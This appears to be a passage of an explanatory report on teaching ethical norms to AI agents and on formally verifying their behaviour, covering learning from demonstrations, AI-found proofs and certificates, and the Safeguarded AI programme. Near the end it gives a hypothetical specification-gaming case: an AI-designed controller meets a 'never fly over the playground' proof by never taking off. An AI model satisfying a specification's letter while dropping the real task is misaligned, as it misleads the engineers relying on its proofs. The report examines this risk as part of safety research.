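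They tested this in a simulated supermarket, where an agent had to find the shopping baskets. The floor had 437 positions, or 349 without the goal and the places the agent couldn't enter. From 1,000 demonstrations, the algorithm learned an obligatory action for 278 of the 349, or 80 percent. An agent that followed the obligations and explored only the permitted alternatives completed the task almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner took about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm took about 50 hours on the same task and recovered a sensible reward for reaching the baskets, but no norms.

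A second algorithm looks for more general duties. It compares demonstrations of whole shopping trips, finds the places that all of them pass through, and records what changed between each place and the next. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper ought to get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave.

The speed is impressive, and the learned rules are much easier to read than a reward function. But the method can't distinguish a duty from a good way of doing the job. A shopper has an obligation to pay, but using a basket is only convenient, and she wrongs no one if she changes her mind and leaves with nothing. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their agent treats as obligatory may only be the best one. EAU has the same weakness when a single reward function covers both mission and ethics.

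The method also assumes that every action has its intended effect. A gust of wind could push a drone into a state that no demonstrator visited, where every action counts as forbidden.

### Common behaviour is not a standard

If every driver on a road exceeded the speed limit, Scheutz and Little's rule would make speeding obligatory and driving at the limit forbidden. Adding one law-abiding demonstrator would make both permissible. Speeding would then stay permissible, however many more were added, as long as the data included one speeder.

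Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, call inferring what is ethical from what people do the naturalistic fallacy, and compare it to arguing that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considers adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. The argument is then valid, but Kim and colleagues reject the premise because people regularly behave badly. Most people cheat a little, for example, and whole societies have practised slavery.

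One reply is to learn only from good examples. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching considerate pedestrians, and suggest that on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people. Whoever chooses the pedestrians has therefore already applied a norm. The demonstrators in the supermarket study, for example, behaved well because Scheutz and Little had trained them with penalties from hand-written programs that detected violations such as shoplifting, collisions and standing too close to other shoppers. Demonstrations can still be a good way to pass on a norm that is hard to write down, such as how much space to leave in a narrow aisle, but they don't justify the norm.

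Kim and colleagues question whether professional ethicists would be better teachers. They argue that ethicists often disagree with one another, and that experiments have found their intuitions to be much like everybody else's.

Asking people what they approve of is more promising, since a driver who speeds may well admit that she shouldn't. Malle, Rosen and colleagues, in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose identifying a community's norms empirically and then using its feedback to evaluate how well a robot follows them. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* reports that people teaching norms to a simulated robot naturally mix instructions with comments on its actions, and that the mix depends on how competent the robot seems. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*,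 attach a measure of uncertainty to each norm, using a theory of evidence that can distinguish disagreement from missing answers.

Stated judgements, however, are still facts about people. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that someone who prefers one option to another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and argues that more data of the same kind can't show which. That is a little too pessimistic, because a follow-up question can often expose a misunderstanding, though it can't show that a sincere commitment is right. The Moral Machine website collected over 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should save, and researchers used them to infer how much people in each region valued different victims. Kim and colleagues note that leaving race out of the scenarios was itself an ethical choice, and that the result was neither an accurate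 picture of people's biases nor a justified set of values.

One proposal is to let people supply the principles and use data only for the facts. *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes how this could work. A principle yields a "test proposition", a logical formula that must be true for a rule to be ethical, and machine learning helps to determine whether the formula is true. One such principle requires that the reason for an action would still hold if everyone with the same reason acted on it. Suppose a car could use the hard shoulder to get past a traffic jam. If every driver in the jam did so, the shoulder would fill up too and nobody would gain. Traffic data can show whether the shoulder would fill up, but they don't explain why that should matter.

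This division of labour suits verification well. A designer can write the duty directly, as a 5 percent limit on the risk of crossing the playground. The evidence then has to cover only the route the drone flies, and a near-tie with another route can't change the duty. But somebody has to defend the 5 percent, because the formula no longer follows from anything else.

Deriving duties from a reward is still useful because it shows what the reward encourages, which a designer needs to know before release. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain that an agent with an obligation in EAU is seeking to bring something about when it acts optimally. The result of this check is therefore a fact about the reward. If a company learned its reward from reckless drivers, the check could correctly report that its car ought to drive recklessly.

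## Can AI make specifications and proofs cheap enough?

An engineer who wants to prove that a drone meets its duty about the playground needs a formula for the duty, a model of the drone and a proof. Specialists have mostly produced these by hand, which is one reason the published checks are so small. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI should do much of this work. Its scheme has three parts, which correspond to the engineer's formula, model and proof: a safety specification, a world model, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model. AI has made far more progress on the proof than on the other two.

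### Finding the proof

*How OpenAI Beat Math* (Palazzolo) reports that OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions to mathematical problems in October 2026. In November, Anthropic proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis and then Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own proof of Valiant's conjecture later the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) calls this conjecture a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

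Proofs are also easy to check if the AI writes them in a language like Lean, whose checker tests every step. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepts OpenAI's disproof of a famous conjecture about high-dimensional solids without having looked at it, because it has a Lean certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues also rely on proofs being easier to check than to find. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so nobody has to understand it.

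Proofs matter for state explosion because they don't have to list the states. A proof can use an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step. Suppose a crossroads has one electronic permit, which a car takes as it enters and returns as it leaves. Let c be the number of cars in the crossing and f the number of free permits.

1. At the start, c = 0 and f = 1, so c + f = 1.
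2. When a car enters, c rises by one and f falls by one.
3. When a car leaves, c falls by one and f rises by one.
4. So c + f is always 1, and two cars are never in the crossing together.

The argument is the same for two cars or a million, but a model checker that records whether each car is waiting, crossing or gone would have about 3.5 billion joint states for twenty cars.

An invariant can also replace the case-by-case check of the Liverpool robot's ethical component. Dennis and colleagues went through 65,536 combinations of outcomes for four actions, and ten actions would have over a trillion. If the program examines the actions one at a time and keeps the least bad so far, the invariant is that no action examined so far is better than the one kept. This remains true whether or not each new action replaces the kept one, provided that "better than" is transitive. The program therefore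 ends with the least bad action, however long the list is.

A student could find both of these invariants, but real programs need many that are much harder to guess. AI could save years of work by finding them. Ammann, who directs the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA, cites seL4 in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. seL4 is the verified core of an operating system, and it withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. People wrote its proof, and the effort needed for such proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size.

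In an example from the talk *Provably Safe AI*, an automated tool extracted the algorithm from a neural network that had learned to add, and rewrote it in Python. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. If this worked for a drone's learned controller, an engineer could verify a short program instead of a network. However, addition is a toy problem, and its correct answers are already known.

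### Certifying an "ought"

The permit shows what the cars *will* do if they all respect it. An "ought" in Expected Act Utilitarianism needs more, because the engineer has to show which policies are best. AI could supply a certificate for this too. It consists of a number V(s) for every state s, which the AI proposes as a ceiling on what any policy can earn from there. The ceiling is valid for the hospital drone if, for every state and every action a,

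$$V(s) \ge 0.9\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(r(s') + V(s')\big),$$

where r(s′) is the reward for entering the next state.

Suppose the penalty for entering the playground is 10 and the AI proposes ceilings of 8.01 at the depot, 9 at the playground and 0 after arrival. At the depot, the right-hand side is 7.02 for the short route and 8.0055 for the long one, both below 8.01. At the playground it is 9, equal to the ceiling. So no policy earns more than 8.01 from the depot, and a policy that starts with the short route earns at most 7.02. Always taking the long route earns 8.00, so every optimal policy takes the long route, and the drone ought to keep its risk of a crossing below 0.05.

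For a large model, the AI could propose V as a formula in the drone's position, speed and battery level. The checker would then test the inequality without repeating the search for the best policy. The Oregon checker instead computes the values state by state, so its work grows with the number of states even when a short formula would describe them all.

Checking a certificate can still take a lot of computation. Ammann's thesis treats neural certificates as far easier for a computer to check than to find, but Ren and colleagues needed 5.5 hours to check a small neural barrier for a system with six variables. In such cases the learned network supplies only the function, so the checker still has to prove that an inequality holds over a continuous region. A Lean proof takes less computation to check because it spells out why the inequality holds, but the AI then has to find that argument as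 well as the function.

### What no search can find

A false statement has no proof in a sound system. The claim that the highway car had a duty to avoid every future collision was false, because other drivers could always cause one. A better prover could only confirm this faster, ideally with an example of such a crash.

The undecidability of hybrid automata also limits AI, since an AI is a program. No program can decide every case, but AI can still settle individual ones, as mathematicians do, so a proof about a particular drone remains possible.

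Proof length is a more practical concern. Deciding whether a system of many small interacting automata can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete. If every safe system of this kind had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, then NP would equal PSPACE, which most researchers doubt. Some safe systems therefore probably have only very long proofs. Engineers can respond by designing systems that are easy to prove safe, such as the crossroads with its single permit.

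Such doubts about complexity are unproven, and AI has recently overturned one of them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Many verification questions, such as whether a drone can break a rule within 50 steps, translate into such puzzles. The disproof concerns how solving time grows as puzzles get larger, so by itself it doesn't show whether puzzles of practical size have become easier.

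AI has also proved that some tasks are hard. The proofs of Valiant's conjecture show that the permanent, a number calculated from a square table, has no algebraic circuits of polynomial size. In Anthropic's version, the circuits for an n × n table need a size of at least

$$\exp\big(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n)\big),$$

which is more than any polynomial but less than exponential.

### The linear-programming test

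Linear programming is the problem of finding the best values for variables that must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for this problem on 24 November 2026. As Huiberts explains, Khachiyan's ellipsoid method had already solved it in weakly polynomial time, meaning the number of arithmetic operations may also grow with the number of bits in the data. With a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations no longer depends on the number of bits.

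This looks like exactly the kind of breakthrough that verification needs, because model checking of an MDP can use linear programs. Each state becomes a variable, and each action in a state becomes an inequality. For the drone's lowest possible risk of crossing the playground, the program is

$$\text{maximise } x \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le 0.2, \quad x \le 0.01 + 0.5x.$$

The first inequality describes the short route and the second the long one. The answer is x = 0.02, as before.

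These probabilities could already be computed in polynomial time through linear programming. With the new algorithm, writing 0.0100000001 instead of 0.01 no longer has to increase the number of operations. Yinyu Ye had proved in 2011 that classical methods are strongly polynomial for discounted rewards with a fixed discount factor, like the drone's 0.9.

The main obstacle is the number of states, which determines the size of the linear program. Any algorithm that works on the program has to read it first. The table is based on a computer that reads a billion states per second.

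| Model | States | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole compiled from a log | 50,000 | 50 microseconds |
| Quadrotor, 15 values for each variable | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 36 hours |
| The same, with cells half as wide | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 17 years |
| Twenty cars with ten states each | 10²⁰ | 3,200 years |

Kalai also lists a result that is more useful for verification, a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games with perfect information, in which two opponents take turns and chance decides some of the moves. A checker has to solve such a game when it assumes another driver will do the worst possible thing. In October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) had listed only quasipolynomial algorithms for these games, with running times that grow slightly faster than a polynomial. Again, though, the new algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of positions, and each extra driver multiplies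 that number. An invariant can avoid this growth because it can be proved from the rules of the game without listing every position.

### Writing the norm

An AI can turn an English rule into a formula in seconds, but the formula may be in the wrong logic. Lawniczak (2025), in *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning*, shows the effect of this choice by formalising sample provisions of the European Union's AI Act by hand and testing them with automated provers. A prover derived a contradiction when a duty from Article 16 and the duty that applies after its breach were written in standard deontic logic. When the same provisions were written in a logic with conditional obligations, a model finder confirmed that they were consistent. The model finder ran out of time in one extension that also represents agents.

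A prover can find a contradiction without knowing what the law means, but it is harder to check whether a consistent formula has the right meaning. *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) tested a related task, in which language models judged cases directly instead of writing formulas. The models had to decide whether 200 uses of personal data complied with one article of Japanese privacy law. A single model was right on 51 percent of the cases, while a team of four, with separate roles for law, business context, risk and the final decision, was right on 72 percent.

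The average hides a sharp difference between easy and hard cases:

| Cases | Single model | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 50 clear violations | 50 right | 50 right |
| 50 clear cases of compliance | 8 right | 45 right |
| 100 that turned on consent or were ambiguous | 44 right | 49 right |

On the last hundred, the team did no better than chance, and on the ambiguous half of them, it did no better than the single model. All the agents used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so current models would probably score much higher. But a higher score would only mean closer agreement with the researchers' labels. Reasonable people would write different labels for a word like "reckless", and the same problem affects any accuracy figure for translation into logic.

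AI may be more useful for critiquing formulas than for writing them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. Suppose the rule is "keep away from the playground when children are there". One formula bans flights over the playground during school hours, and another bans them whenever the camera detects a child. A solver looks for situations that only one formula forbids, and finds a Saturday afternoon with children on the swings and a Tuesday morning when the playground is empty. The designer can decide whether to allow the flight in each case without reading any logic.

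This method can't reveal a mistake that both formulas share. If neither covers the street where children wait to cross, the solver won't detect the omission. Some of the answers are also value judgements. Calinescu and colleagues mention a tool guided by a language model that helps people resolve conflicts between rules. Such a tool can suggest shortening the care robot's ban on emergency calls from four minutes to one, but people must still decide whether the user's refusal should count for one minute or four.

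A mistake in the formula also becomes more dangerous as the search gets stronger. If an engineer asks an AI for a controller and a proof that it never flies over the playground, a controller that never takes off satisfies the request. ARIA's interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), argues that a proof is harder to cheat than a set of tests because it has to cover every case. That is true of the formula as written, but the checker can't detect that the formula left out the requirement to make the delivery.

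Mathematics is unusually well protected against this problem. Researchers had studied the polynomial Hirsch conjecture for years before OpenAI disproved it, so they knew exactly what the statement should be. By contrast, a formula about one town's playground may be a day old and have had perhaps two readers.

### Building the model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that language models write world models as probabilistic programs, which people can read and audit. They grade world models from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (the specification holds in all possible worlds). A black-box simulator learned from data is at level 1, and a model that experts have fully audited is at level 3. The cart-pole model compiled from a log probably falls between these two levels, because a person can inspect any one of its 3 million transitions but could hardly inspect them all.

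They concede that an accurate model of a human being may never be readable. They propose instead to model each person as able to do anything within a set of possible behaviours, and to require a proof that covers all of them. This is sound for prohibitions that the system can obey on its own. For duties that depend on other people, like the highway car's, somebody still has to decide which behaviours to exclude.

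AI can draft the equations of motion for a new drone and suggest which unknowns, such as the wind, the drone's errors have in common. But it can't reduce the number of flights that a given statistical argument requires.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) considers the gap between model and world decisive. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but only to show that the program had no internal bugs. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 percent of the total failure risk of Mars missions, so even a perfect proof would leave the other 80 percent.

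Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA. Proving that its products can't harm anyone would require simulating them inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, which was about the limit of what anyone could do. Google's researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to store a map of one-millionth of a brain.

Some of the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues describe are much narrower, such as that a DNA machine can't make certain listed pathogens, or that a computer chip works only within a set area. For the drone, guaranteeing that it stays outside a boundary in winds of up to 15 metres per second requires a model of the drone and the wind, while guaranteeing that it never harms a child requires a model of children as well. Dickson is convincing about the second guarantee, but engineers can often replace it with the first, as long as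 they don't advertise the second.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose handling inaccurate models by including the inaccuracy in the guarantee. This avoids overstating the guarantee, but small errors at each step add up, so the guarantee may be very weak by the end of a long flight.

### The dispute since 2024

Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs but not, in the near term, with modelling and specification, and that major help would come only with superintelligence, if at all. Evidence from 2026 strongly supports the optimism about proofs. Supporters of guaranteed safety have moved closer to Dickson's view that the difficulty lies in modelling and specification. According to Ammann, as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to audit carefully.

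ARIA gave Safeguarded AI a budget of £59 million, and Dalrymple was its first director. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised models, because it expected general models to gain the same abilities. It moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme then also dropped a planned call for cyber-physical projects and turned mainly to cybersecurity. Its stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for secure software, not a failure to give guarantees about physical systems. Existing projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, and Ammann still lists medical devices and robots that work among people as possible later applications. But the decision postpones the demonstration that would have tested Dickson's argument most directly.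 Even a critic can support the new focus. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* favours using AI to build verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

Both sides also recognise that a proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether the circuits in front of her match those in the proof, and expects continuous inspection to be necessary. Ammann lists the same problem among the programme's open questions. In a fleet of drones, a worn motor or a software update could make a drone differ from the one described in the proof.

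The programme plans to build tools that let a small human team direct and audit many AI agents as they write specifications. The tools would show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions instead of long proofs. They would have to save a lot of time, because if the agents wrote 1,000 rules a day and a person needed ten minutes to judge each one, reviewing them would take 21 people working full time.
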